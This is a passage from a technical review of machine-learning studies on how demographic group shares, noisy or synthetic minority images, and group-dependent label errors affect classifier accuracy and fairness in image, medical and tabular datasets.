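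More data doesn't remove this mismatch, but it does reduce the shortage of rare examples. Accordingly, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that the best training ratio moved closer to the test ratio as the training set grew. Under the law of Rolf and colleagues, however, the best share doesn't depend on $n$ if the groups have the same exponent.

The two results are compatible because Rolf and colleagues gave each of their CIFAR groups the same mix of labels, so changing the share of animals leaves "air" and "land" at 50% each. When groups have different label frequencies, changing the group mix also changes the class mix, and both effects operate at once.

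Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also held the minority class at 200 images and added majority images. Accuracy on a balanced test set rose until the classes were about equal in size, then fell. The extra majority images helped until the class proportions in training differed too much from those in the test set.

### Men and women in CelebA

Li and colleagues used 5,000 CelebA photographs to train a small residual network to recognise blond hair, with men as the minority in one test and women in the other. The two tests showed opposite trends, which are harder to interpret because the labels also differ between men and women in CelebA.

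Li and colleagues call this consistent with their theory that adding data from the wider of two groups lowers accuracy. Men are the wider group, which would explain why accuracy fell as their share of the images grew. The researchers disregard small fluctuations that appeared when men made up less than 1% of the images (fewer than 50 photographs).

The covariance norms, however, differ by only about 4% (5.18 for men and 4.97 for women). With equal means close to zero, raising the share of men from 10% to 50% would increase $S$, the average size of the inputs in the theory, by less than 2%. The theory's constants are too loose to predict the effect on accuracy. But if the error rate changed by a similar proportion, an error of 10% would become 10.2%. That is a difference of one image in a test set of 500, where the sampling error would be about 1.3 percentage points. The groups could differ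 more in directions that matter for hair colour, since a norm summarises a whole covariance matrix in one number, but Li and colleagues would need to show this.

The labels may also explain the result. In the full CelebA training set, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. If Li and colleagues drew their photographs at random within each sex, changing the proportion of women also greatly changed the number of blond examples.

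| Minority | Its share of the 5,000 images | Blond examples |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 1,100 (22%) |
| Men | 50% | 656 (13%) |
| Women | 10% | 212 (4%) |
| Women | 50% | 656 (13%) |

Adding men reduces the number of blond examples, while adding women increases it. This difference between the two tests is much larger than the 4% difference in spread. Whether it could produce the reported trends depends on the test images. In a random sample of men, a classifier that always answered "not blond" would be right 98% of the time, so a shortage of blond examples should if anything raise men's accuracy. It could lower their accuracy if the test set contained many blond men.

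One could separate the two explanations by drawing equal numbers of blond and non-blond photographs from each sex, then varying the share of each sex. CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men, just enough for the 1,250 needed for a 50% share. If the opposite trends remained, the label mix could not be the cause.

### From none of a group to nothing else

Alloula and colleagues ran the broadest test of group shares, covering many attributes in each of four datasets. They trained a network on a random sample of the data, then fine-tuned it separately on 11 training sets of equal size, in which a group's share ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They used three starting networks and three random splits, for nine runs at each share.

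The datasets were a Coloured MNIST with odd and even digits as the classes, chest X-rays classified by whether they show fluid around the lungs, photographs of skin lesions, and the CivilComments collection of online comments. For each attribute, Alloula and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy against its share of the training data, then averaged the slopes of the two groups. A slope of 0.1 means that balanced accuracy on a group rises by about ten percentage points as its share goes from 0% to 100%.

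| Dataset | Attribute | Slope, whole network fine-tuned | Slope, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| | Location on the body | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| | Age | 0.049 | −0.011 |
| | Random split | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| | Age | 0.009 | 0.002 |
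| | Sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| | Random split | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| | Random split | 0.008 | −0.001 |

Alloula and colleagues give the range of slopes as 0 to 0.14, though the largest value in their tables is slightly lower. The random splits are a useful baseline, because a classifier doesn't need data from a randomly formed group to classify that group accurately. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the random splits produced slopes of up to 0.01 in either direction. For chest X-rays, where the random slope was zero, the slopes for view and scanner are clearly real, but sex and race (−0.003) made practically no difference.

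The loss changed about twice as steeply when a group's share was between 0 and 10% or between 90 and 100% as it did over the whole range, so a straight line misses part of the pattern. The first few examples of a group help the most, as they do under the power law. The network was also slightly more sensitive to the mix when it was fine-tuned on fewer X-rays.

Three common explanations predict which groups should benefit from a larger share of the training data: those that were rare in the original data, those on which the network was initially less accurate, and those with unbalanced labels. Alloula and colleagues correlated each property with the change in loss.

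| Property of the group | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of original training data | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Starting accuracy | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Label imbalance | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.95 |

None of the explanations holds in every case. X-rays that show support devices, such as tubes, made up less than a quarter of the original data, yet the network did no better on them when their share rose. Still, the explanations are better described as unreliable than wrong, because starting accuracy had a statistically significant correlation with the benefit in two of the three datasets. For the comments, starting accuracy and label imbalance both correlated very strongly with the benefit, but the comments supply only 12 groups from six attributes, so those correlations could easily have a common cause.

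### Separation inside the network

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group needs its own examples when the network represents it differently from other groups. They compare the values in the network's second-to-last layer for two groups with the same label, such as men and women who both have fluid around the lungs. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

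They prove a bound for networks in which only the last layer changes. Take two classifiers trained on different group mixes, and let $\varepsilon$ be the distance between the groups. The change in balanced accuracy on group $a$ then satisfies

$$|\text{Acc}'(a) - \text{Acc}''(a)| \;\le\; 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

where the last term is the change in overall balanced accuracy. The proof is short. With the representation fixed, a classifier amounts to a division of the representation space into two regions, one for each label. For images with a given label, the share that falls in the correct region can differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between one group and everyone. Each of the two classifiers contributes one such difference, hence the factor of 2.

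If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by half a point, changing the mix can shift a group's accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The bound only sets a maximum, so accuracy on well-separated groups may depend strongly on their shares or not at all. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, the bound rules nothing out.

The measured distances also differ from the $\varepsilon$ in the theorem. Estimating the distance between distributions in a thousand dimensions would take far too much data, so Alloula and colleagues estimated it for each dimension separately and took the average. Two groups can look alike in every dimension and still differ in how the dimensions combine, so the average can be well below $\varepsilon$. Small samples, however, inflate the estimate. For the skin lesions, even random groups had an estimated distance above 0.25. The measured distances are therefore better for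 ranking attributes than for guaranteeing that a group's share won't matter.

The distances between groups rank the drops in accuracy quite well. The clearest case is Coloured MNIST, where the task depends on the digit but not on its colour. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits, which was close to that of a random split. Accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply as their share approached zero, while accuracy on red and green digits stayed about the same. The groups had equal label frequencies, equal starting accuracy and equal shares of the original data, so none of the three common explanations could have predicted the difference.

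In the three real datasets, groups that were further apart gained more from a larger share of the training data. This held when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch, and the effects were then up to ten times as steep as when they trained only the last layer. These correlations range from 0.33 to 0.93. Alloula and colleagues describe them as equally strong, but 0.33 is weak for a correlation across a handful of attributes.

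Alloula and colleagues then tried two large models already trained on more than a million medical images, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. The distances were largest for imaging attributes, such as the view, and smaller for age, ethnicity and sex. Balancing the fine-tuning data by view or scanner raised accuracy, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. They give the gain for the imaging groups as 0.02 in one place and as about 3 percentage points in another. Either gain is modest, but ranking the attributes by distance is useful because a hospital could measure the distances before collecting new data.

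### Forcing the groups together

A correlation does not show whether separation causes the sensitivity, so Alloula and colleagues added a penalty to the original training on chest X-rays. The penalty pushed the average representations of frontal and side views closer together for each label. They then varied the shares again for five attributes with large distances.

| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
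|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between groups | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| Slope of accuracy against share | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.4% | 73.7% |

The distance fell by 13% and the sensitivity disappeared. Alloula and colleagues reasonably call this preliminary evidence of a causal role. The slope was only 0.010 to begin with, and the bound doesn't explain the change, because at a distance of 0.87 it still allows accuracy to change by any amount.

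The lower overall accuracy is a bigger problem. A network that has lost almost six points of accuracy may also have lost the features that extra examples of a group would have taught it to use. In that case, a flat response would indicate damage to the network rather than a representation that serves both groups equally well. The evidence would be much more convincing if a penalty reduced the distance by the same amount without lowering accuracy.

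### Reversals and flat responses

When the response is flat, extra minority examples help accuracy on the minority only as much as the majority examples they replace, whereas a reversal requires them to help less. Most of the surprising results in these experiments are flat responses, including those for sex and race in the chest X-rays and for colour in MNIST. Their small negative slopes are no larger than those random splits can produce.

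In the skin-lesion data, the effect for age looks more like a reversal. When Alloula and colleagues retrained only the last layer, balanced accuracy on an age group fell as its share rose, with a slope of −0.011 against −0.001 for a random split. But the loss and the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, both improved. The network ranked lesions slightly better, but its threshold for classifying them had become worse.

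Label frequencies could explain this. About 8% of the lesions in patients under 50 are malignant, compared with 27% in older patients. A last layer trained only on the younger group will tend to predict "benign" and miss more of that group's cancers. These misses lower balanced accuracy sharply because the few malignant lesions count for half of the score. Fine-tuning the whole network on the same mixes gave a positive slope of 0.049, so the reversal doesn't seem to be a fixed property of the two age groups.

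The CelebA test is the only one here in which accuracy clearly fell as the minority share grew. It covers one task and one pair of groups, and the number of blond examples may have changed along with the share. It shows that a reversal can occur in photographs, but it is weak evidence that group spread is the cause.

There is better evidence that extra data from *other* groups can do harm. One example is the rise and fall that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found when they added majority images. Rolf and colleagues found another in the skin-lesion archive, which combines several medical studies. The largest study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. All of its images are benign, and many contain coloured dots that make them easy to recognise. Leaving SONIC out raised the area under the ROC curve on the remaining studies from 0.890 to 0.905. Rolf and colleagues think the different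 label frequencies may partly explain this result, which their own law rules out.

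## Experiments that add noisy or synthetic minority images

Researchers can also enlarge a minority group without collecting new photographs, by adding altered copies of existing ones or generating artificial ones. Li and colleagues added noisy copies of men's photographs to a CelebA training set and found that accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the noise. They take this as support for their theorem, in which a moderate group spread gives the best bounds. Simpler explanations also predict a peak, and some fit the details of the experiment better.

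### Noisy copies of men and aeroplanes

The CelebA training set had 4,000 women and 1,000 men. Li and colleagues picked 300 of the men and added a noisy copy of each, made by adding independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\delta^2$ to every pixel value. The copies kept their original labels. They then trained a small residual network to recognise blond hair and tested it on photographs of 500 men and 500 women.

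Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and $\delta^2$ ranged from about 0.0001 to 1. The standard deviation of the noise therefore ranged from about 0.01, which is barely visible, to 1, the difference between black and white. As $\delta^2$ increased, accuracy on men and average accuracy both rose and then fell. The same happened in a four-class version that combined blond hair with pale skin.

A second experiment used CIFAR-10, with aeroplanes as the minority.

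| | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4,000 women | 8,000 animals |
| Minority | 1,000 men | 2,000 aeroplanes |
| Images chosen for noise | 300 men | 1,000 aeroplanes |
| Task | Blond or not | Animal or aeroplane |
| Network | ResNet 9 | LeNet 5 |
| Pixel values | 0 to 1 | 0 to 255 |

Accuracy on aeroplanes and average accuracy again rose and then fell. The noise scales differ, and a standard deviation of 25.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 0.1 on CelebA. The group is also the class in this version, so the experiment is a test of class imbalance.

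### Share, spread and sampling error

The 300 copies raise the men's share of the CelebA training set from 20% to 24.5% at every noise level, so the minority fraction can't explain the rise and fall.

The test set is small for measuring a peak. If accuracy on men is near 90%, 500 photographs give a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Comparisons between noise levels are a little more precise if they use the same photographs. For example, if exactly one of two networks is right on 30 of the 500, the margin on their difference in accuracy is about 2.1 points. The average is not an independent check, because accuracy on men makes up half of it.

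It's also unclear how much the noise changes the group's spread. Only 300 of the 1,300 images of men carry noise, so it adds $0.23\,\delta^2$ to the variance in every direction of pixel space. Spread in the theory is the largest variance in any direction, which is already large in photographs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If the overall brightness of the photographs varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance in that one direction would be about 1,500, and even the heaviest noise would add only 0.23.

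The noise could still spread the group out in the network's feature space, because the network may amplify fine grain in the images. Li and colleagues measured this spread for the clean groups. Repeating the measurement at each noise level would show whether accuracy peaks when the spread is moderate.

They also tried cropping instead of adding noise, by cutting a random square of width $w$ out of each chosen photograph and enlarging it to the original size. Accuracy again peaked at an intermediate $w$. A larger crop differs less from the original, and at full width it is an exact copy, although they describe a larger $w$ as adding more variance. Accuracy was therefore lower for near-copies and for small fragments, which may leave out the hair. One would expect this if a useful copy must both differ from the original and be recognisable, regardless of how it changes the group's spread.

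### Why a little noise could help

Adding an almost noise-free copy of a training photograph only doubles that photograph's weight in training. Zada, Benou and Irani (2021) explain in *Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data* that this does little for a rare class, because repeating its examples increases the size of their gradient but hardly changes its direction. The network therefore fits the same few images more tightly. The authors add that slightly noisy copies have the same problem because they are very close to the originals.

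Somewhat stronger noise acts as regularisation, meaning that it discourages the network from fitting accidental details. The linear case is exact. If a model predicts $y$ by $\beta^\top x$ and the input carries noise $\varepsilon$ of variance $\delta^2$ in each coordinate, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \beta^\top (x+\varepsilon))^2\big] = (y-\beta^\top x)^2 + \delta^2\,\|\beta\|^2$$

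The second term is the penalty on large weights used in ridge regression, and *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) describes this equivalence as well known. Bishop proved an approximate version for neural networks in 1995. As *Quantum machine learning* (2017) summarises it, training with squared error on inputs with small added noise is equivalent to training on clean inputs with a Tikhonov penalty, which favours smooth functions. For a network with output $f(x)$, the penalty is roughly $\delta^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, so it is large wherever a small change in the image would change the output a lot.

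In the CelebA experiment, the penalty applies only around the 300 copied photographs, and its linear version averages $0.057\,\delta^2\|\beta\|^2$ over all 5,300 images. Such a penalty helps when data is scarce but does harm when it is too strong, so it could produce a peak in accuracy even if the minority's spread played no role. Adding noisy copies of photographs of 300 women instead would test this. If accuracy on men still rose and fell, the men's spread could not be the cause.

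### Why a lot of noise could hurt

Hair colour is unusually resistant to heavy noise. With $\delta^2 = 1$, averaging the colour over 5,000 pixels of hair leaves an error of only about 0.014. The outline that shows which pixels are hair is much harder to recover, so the noise probably makes the copies less useful. That would explain why the gain disappears, but not why accuracy would drop below its level without any copies.

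The noise may also mark the group. Every noisy image in the CIFAR-10 experiment is an aeroplane, so a network can classify these images correctly from the noise alone, without learning to recognise features such as wings. In CelebA, about 2% of men are blond, so a random sample of 300 men would include about six blond men, and noise would almost always occur with the label "not blond". Noise then becomes a spurious feature that is absent from the test images.

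Zada and colleagues found a third mechanism, which involves batch normalisation. This standard component of residual networks rescales the values inside the network to a fixed mean and variance. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, and at test time it uses running averages of them from training. If the training batches mix ordinary and noisy images, these averages don't match the statistics of a test set of ordinary images.

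They tested this on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the 20 smallest classes have only 5 to 12 images each. They added noisy copies of real images, mostly to the rare classes, and trained a separate network for each noise level. With standard batch normalisation, accuracy fell as the noise grew. When they normalised the noisy images separately, accuracy rose and then levelled off at a standard deviation of about 75, where hardly anything of the original image remains. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this is a $\delta^2$ of about 0.09, well within the range that Li and colleagues covered.

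Images with almost no information about their class were therefore at least as useful as recognisable copies, so the loss of information can't have caused the fall in that experiment. The result is less decisive about whether spread caused it, because separate normalisation also shrinks the values that the noise inflated.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the CelebA experiment. Noise images made up about a quarter of each batch in Zada and colleagues' work but only 6% of Li and colleagues' training set, so any distortion of the averages would be smaller in the latter. LeNet 5 dates from 1998, long before batch normalisation, so unless Li and colleagues added it, the fall on CIFAR-10 must have another cause, probably the grain that marks every noisy aeroplane image.

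### Images of pure noise

Zada and colleagues went on to drop the photographs altogether. Their method first evens out the class sizes by repeating images of the rarer classes (oversampling), then replaces some of the repeats with random noise that keeps the label. For a class with $n_i$ images, the probability of replacement is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 - \frac{n_i}{n_{\max}}\right)$$

where $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest class. The rarest classes therefore get noise in almost a third of their training slots, while the largest gets none. The noise has the same average colour and variance as the dataset and is new in every pass, so the network can't memorise it.

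Lee and Lee (2023), in *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, rebuilt the method and repeated the main experiments. The table gives average accuracy on a balanced test set for classifiers trained on a version of CIFAR-10 whose classes range from 5,000 to 50 images.

| Training method | Zada and colleagues | Lee and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.6% | 81.2% |
| Oversampling throughout | 75.1% | 74.8% |
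| Oversampling in the last phase only | 83.0% | 83.2% |
| Last phase with noise, standard normalisation | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| Last phase with noise, separate normalisation | 84.6% | 85.0% |

Repeating minority images from the start was worse than doing nothing, and adding noise helped only with separate normalisation. The gain was largest in the rarest classes. Lee and Lee found that noise raised accuracy on the two smallest classes by 8.2 points and lowered it on the two largest by 0.9, compared with oversampling in the last phase.

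The results also depend on which images end up in the reduced dataset. On three published versions of that dataset, the noise method scored 84.2%, 85.0% and 87.1%. It beat late oversampling on all three, by 1.8 to 5.5 points.

A noise image carries no information except its label, so part of the gain may come from training the network to predict rare classes more often. Lee and Lee tested this with images that belonged to none of the ten classes, and the network trained with noise assigned them to rare classes more often. It also misclassified fewer rare-class images as common ones. Moving the decision threshold towards the rare classes would have a similar effect, which helps here because the test set is balanced.

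This can't be the whole explanation, because noise also helped on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, where all classes are equally common. Lee and Lee measured a rise in accuracy from 87.2% to 88.6% with a large network. With a smaller network, accuracy fell slightly, from 86.5% to 86.2%, so the regularising effect isn't dependable.

The method doesn't transfer directly to groups such as men in CelebA, where the labels are hair colours. A noise image added for the class "aeroplane" gets the label "aeroplane", but one added for men has no natural hair-colour label. If most of the images added for men were labelled "not blond", they would push the network towards that answer for everyone. With equal numbers of both labels, they would regularise the network but not usefully shift its threshold.

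### Equal noise, unequal harm

The noise in these experiments affects only the copies used for training, whereas Khani and Liang studied noise that affects everyone's data, both during training and when the model is used.

In one of their examples, each person has a true score, and the task is to predict that score from a noisy measurement. Scores in the common group have mean 1 and variance 0.5, and scores in the rare group have mean 4 and variance 1. The noise has variance 1 for everyone. Let $\Lambda$ be the noise variance divided by the total variance of the measurements. As under a ridge penalty, the fitted slope is too small, here $1-\Lambda$ times the true one. With $\mu$ for the overall mean, the expected squared error on a group with mean $\mu_g$ and variance $V_g$ is

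$$\Lambda^2\big[V_g + (\mu_g - \mu)^2\big] + (1-\Lambda)^2$$

The second term is the same for both groups, but the first is larger for a group that is widely spread or far from the overall mean. Khani and Liang made the rare group a third of the population, but the formula also gives the errors for other shares.

| Share of the rare group | 10% | 33% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common group, average prediction | 0.13 too high | 0.27 too high | 0.38 too high |
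| Rare group, average prediction | 1.14 too low | 0.55 too low | 0.38 too low |
| Common group, squared error | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Rare group, squared error | 1.82 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These figures assume unlimited data, so a larger share helps the rare group only by moving the overall mean closer to it. This benefit increases with the share but requires noise, because without noise $\Lambda$ is zero and the model predicts every score perfectly at any share.

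Giving the model each person's group removes the average error in both groups, because the model can then pull predictions towards each group's mean. But two people with the same true score would get different predictions on average if they belonged to different groups. At a minority share of one third, the gap would be 1.8 points.

Khani and Liang added equal noise to three real datasets, which cover crime rates in US communities, law students' grades and secondary-school pupils' grades. The gap in squared error between groups grew in the crime data, where the groups differ strongly. In the law school data, where 86% of students are white, the gap between white and non-white students also grew, as long as the model didn't know their race. The gap between male and female law students, who have similar averages and variances, did not grow.

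All of these models are linear regressions. A classifier loses accuracy only when the shrinkage moves a prediction across the decision threshold, so the harm to a group also depends on how many of its members are close to the threshold. Image networks can learn to filter out some of the noise, which a linear model with one measurement per feature can't.

### Generated minority examples

A noisy copy is a crude synthetic example. Choosing a photograph at random and adding Gaussian noise is the same as sampling from a kernel density estimate, which places a Gaussian cloud around each known example. Such estimates are usually best at an intermediate width, because very narrow clouds only reproduce the sample and very wide ones blur away its structure. The peak that Li and colleagues found could be the best width for imitating men's photographs. If so, a better generator should give a larger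 gain than any amount of noise.

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, analyse what a generator can achieve. They measure unfairness by the Equal Opportunity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of positive cases that the classifier finds. Suppose group A makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, more than half, and group B the rest. Under certain conditions, the best possible classifier for that population has a gap of at least

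$$\frac{\kappa\, c_\Psi\, c'}{\bar\omega_A\, \bar\omega_B}\left(\alpha - \frac12\right)$$

Here $\bar\omega_A$ and $\bar\omega_B$ are the groups' shares of all positive cases. The constant $\kappa$ measures how much group B is over-represented among the positive cases that narrowly miss the threshold, and $c_\Psi$ measures the density of positive cases there. Balancing the groups narrows the gap by at least the same amount.

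The constant $c'$ determines whether group size matters at all. It comes from a formula for how the log-odds of a positive label, $\Psi$, change at an input $x$ as group B's share $w$ grows:

$$\frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial w} = \frac{g_A(x)\,g_B(x)\,\big(\eta_B(x)-\eta_A(x)\big)}{q_w(x,0)\,q_w(x,1)}$$

The $g$s are the densities of the two groups' inputs, the $q$s are the densities of each label at $x$, and $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ are the chances of a positive label in each group. Increasing group B's share raises the odds exactly where its members are more likely to be positive than members of group A with the same features. If both groups follow the same rule, then $\eta_A = \eta_B$, the odds don't change and the theorem gives no gap. Li and colleagues assume a single rule, so group share has an effect in their theory because that rule is estimated from limited data. Here the groups' rules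 conflict, and more data with the same mix doesn't help.

One remedy is to add synthetic examples to each combination of group and label until it is as large as the largest one. The guaranteed improvement then shrinks by an amount proportional to the square root of the generator's error. Ma and colleagues note that a perfect generator with unlimited data would only match reweighting. A real generator can do better if it adds examples where real ones are sparse or uses knowledge from other data.

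Full balance may not be the best allocation, so they also propose a method to search for a better one. It starts with no synthetic data and tries adding or removing a fixed amount in one combination at a time. It estimates the gap and the error rate for each option by cross-validation on real examples. Among the options that keep the loss of accuracy within a set limit, it picks the one with the smallest gap, and it repeats this until the improvement becomes negligible. Before stopping, it also checks nearby allocations that change several combinations at once.

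In a simulation, group A had 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative training examples, and group B had 1,000 and 3,000. SMOTE, a standard generator, created new examples by interpolating between neighbouring real ones. The results are averages over 200 runs on a balanced test set.

| Training data | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Full balance, reweighting | 23.6 points | 73.5% |
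| Full balance, SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% |
| Adaptive allocation, reweighting | 16.7 points | 73.1% |
| Adaptive allocation, SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% |

Changing the allocation narrowed the gap more than adding synthetic examples did. Adaptive reweighting, which creates no new examples, narrowed the gap by almost seven points compared with fully balanced reweighting. Switching from reweighting to SMOTE narrowed it by about two points and also raised accuracy by about two points.

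Another simulation varied only the groups' sizes, reducing group B from 3,000 of 6,000 examples to 60. Under ordinary training, the gap generally widened, although overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. SMOTE narrowed the gap more than reweighting did, but its results became erratic when group B was very small because it had few real examples to interpolate between.

The gap under ordinary training also shrank when Ma and colleagues made positive cases in group B extremely rare, but this was because the classifier missed more positive cases in both groups.

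On COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, the two groups were men and women. Full balancing reduced the gap between them, and adaptive allocation reduced it further, mostly in its first step. Synthetic data from a diffusion model worked about as well as data from SMOTE when the limit was on accuracy. With a separate threshold tuned for each sex, full balancing sometimes led to worse predictions than the original data.

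All these tests used logistic regression on tabular data, where interpolating between two examples usually gives a plausible new one. Interpolating between two photographs pixel by pixel overlays one on the other, so SMOTE and the diffusion model probably wouldn't give similar results on images.

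## Wrong labels in the minority group

A clear photograph can still have the wrong label. Doctors, for example, miss heart disease more often in women than in men, and are more likely to give women a mental health diagnosis instead (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, 2025). A classifier trained on hospital records learns from those diagnoses.

The harm from wrong labels in a minority group depends on the error rate, the direction of the errors, and whether the classifier can tell the groups apart. When 40% of the group's labels are wrong, a classifier may lose almost no accuracy on the group or fail badly on it.

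### Random flips and missed diagnoses

Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give every group two noise rates. A share $\eta_+$ of the group's positive examples have a negative label, and a share $\eta_-$ of its negative examples have a positive one. If $p$ is the true probability that an input is positive, the probability of a positive label is

$$q = (1-\eta_+)\,p + \eta_-\,(1-p)$$

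With enough data, ordinary training learns $q$ instead of $p$. The classifier predicts "positive" when $q$ is above one half, which means

$$p > \frac{1/2 - \eta_-}{1 - \eta_+ - \eta_-}$$

If the two rates are equal and below 50%, the right-hand side is exactly one half, so random flips don't change the predictions of a classifier with unlimited data, even at 40%. They do make classifiers less confident and increase the amount of data they need.

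Missed diagnoses in the training data raise the probability of disease a patient must have before the classifier predicts it. If doctors miss 40% of cases and never diagnose a healthy patient with the disease, the classifier predicts disease only when the true probability is above 83%. A patient with a 75% risk therefore gets a negative prediction, and training on more data of the same kind only reinforces it.

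These formulas assume that every positive example in a group has the same chance of a wrong label, but people make more mistakes on difficult examples. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) imitates this by degrading images and having several trained networks label the results. On CIFAR-10, heavy pixel noise led to too many "frog" labels, while blur often led to too many "cat" labels. Feature noise can therefore cause label noise, so a group with worse photographs may also have more wrong labels.

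When the noise rate depends on the example, it can exceed 50% on the hardest examples even if the average is low. A classifier given more data then learns the wrong answer for those examples, whichever direction the errors take. At moderate rates, though, the difference may be small. Ordinary training on undegraded images reached 84% to 85% accuracy with about 10% of labels wrong, and 78% to 80% with about 20% wrong. An earlier benchmark with imperfect labellers and undegraded images gave 84.4% and 79.1% at similar rates. Islam and colleagues did not divide their data into demographic groups.

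### Telling the groups apart

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, use "separability" for the ease with which a classifier can identify a person's group from an image. It matters because the label probabilities for an image are a weighted average over groups:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

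If the image contains no information about the group, $p(a \mid x)$ is the group's share of the data, and the classifier applies the same average to everyone. It can instead learn a separate rule for each group if the image identifies the group.

Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the data and 40% of the minority's labels are wrong. Then 4% of all labels are wrong. The last two rows of the table assume that the errors are missed diagnoses and that the disease is equally common in both groups.

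| | Groups look alike | Groups look different |
|---|---|---|
| Noise rate the classifier meets, majority | 4% | 0% |
| Noise rate the classifier meets, minority | 4% | 40% |
| True risk needed for a positive prediction, majority | 52% | 50% |
| True risk needed for a positive prediction, minority | 52% | 83% |

When the groups look alike, clean majority labels reduce the effect of the minority's wrong labels, but the majority's accuracy falls slightly. Jones and colleagues note that the harm is then the same in both groups, so comparing their accuracies won't reveal it.

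### An experiment with missed diagnoses

To test this account, Jones and colleagues used five medical datasets, which gave eleven pairings of a dataset with a group attribute. They first trained networks to predict the group and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. They then relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative. For each pairing, they trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on unaltered labels.

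Where separability was below 0.9, neither group lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. At higher separability, the group with missed diagnoses lost more, while the other group was mostly unharmed. In the MIMIC collection of chest X-rays, however, relabelling women's cases also significantly lowered accuracy on men. Jones and colleagues suggest that the network had learned separate rules for the two sexes, leaving fewer examples for each.

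These results fit the theory, but disease frequency could explain much of the pattern. All the combinations above 0.9 use chest X-rays, and all those below use skin or retina images. In the affected groups, 63% to 94% of the X-rays are positive, compared with 10% to 30% of the skin and retina images. Relabelling a quarter of the positives therefore changes 16% to 24% of the group's labels in the X-ray data but only 3% to 8% in the skin and retina data.

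The difference in disease frequency also affects the measured accuracy. If a network missed an extra 10% of positive cases in women, its accuracy on women would fall by 9.1 points in the CheXpert X-ray collection but by only 1.2 points in the HAM10000 skin collection. When Jones and colleagues varied the amount of noise, the datasets mostly kept the same order, but they still differed in disease frequency. A better test would measure the share of positive cases found and alter the same share of labels in every dataset.

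The affected group is sometimes the majority. For example, 65% of the retina images are of women. The closest match to a noisy minority is the comparison by race, where about 22% of the X-rays are of non-White patients and separability is 0.94 to 0.95.

A further test gives better evidence that networks use group information when it helps them predict the labels. Jones and colleagues froze the trained networks and retrained only the last layer to predict the group. Among networks trained on altered labels, those trained on images that revealed more about the group had encoded more about it. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship. Separability limits how much a network can learn about the group, while the difference in label quality makes that information useful for predicting the labels.

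In real data, missed diagnoses can be indistinguishable from a lower rate of disease. If 10% of a group's labels are positive, 10% of its members may have the disease, or about 14% may have it and doctors miss three in ten cases. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) argues that one can always construct opposing causal explanations that fit the same training data. Validation data from the same hospital has the same errors, so even a model with perfect validation accuracy may reproduce them.

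### The value of a noisy label

Random flips leave the threshold alone, but they reduce what each example can teach. In logistic regression, the Fisher information of an example with flip rate $\eta$, relative to the same example with a clean label, is

$$\frac{I_{\text{noisy}}}{I_{\text{clean}}} = (1-2\eta)^2\, \frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

The ratio is $(1-2\eta)^2$ on the decision boundary, where $p$ and $q$ are both one half. At a flip rate of 30% it is 0.16, so about six noisy labels carry as much information as one clean label. More of the information is lost away from the boundary. For an input with a 95% chance of being positive, the same flip rate leaves 3.5% of it.

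*Can Less be More?* (Liu and Wang, 2021) proves a bound for more general classifiers that supports the same conclusion. Its main term grows as $1/(1-2\eta)$. Such terms usually shrink as one over the square root of the number of examples, so compensating for the noise takes $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as much data.

In the table, the total number of examples is fixed, the majority's labels are all correct, and 30% of the minority's labels are wrong. Each value is the information near the boundary as a share of what a dataset of the same size with no wrong labels would provide.

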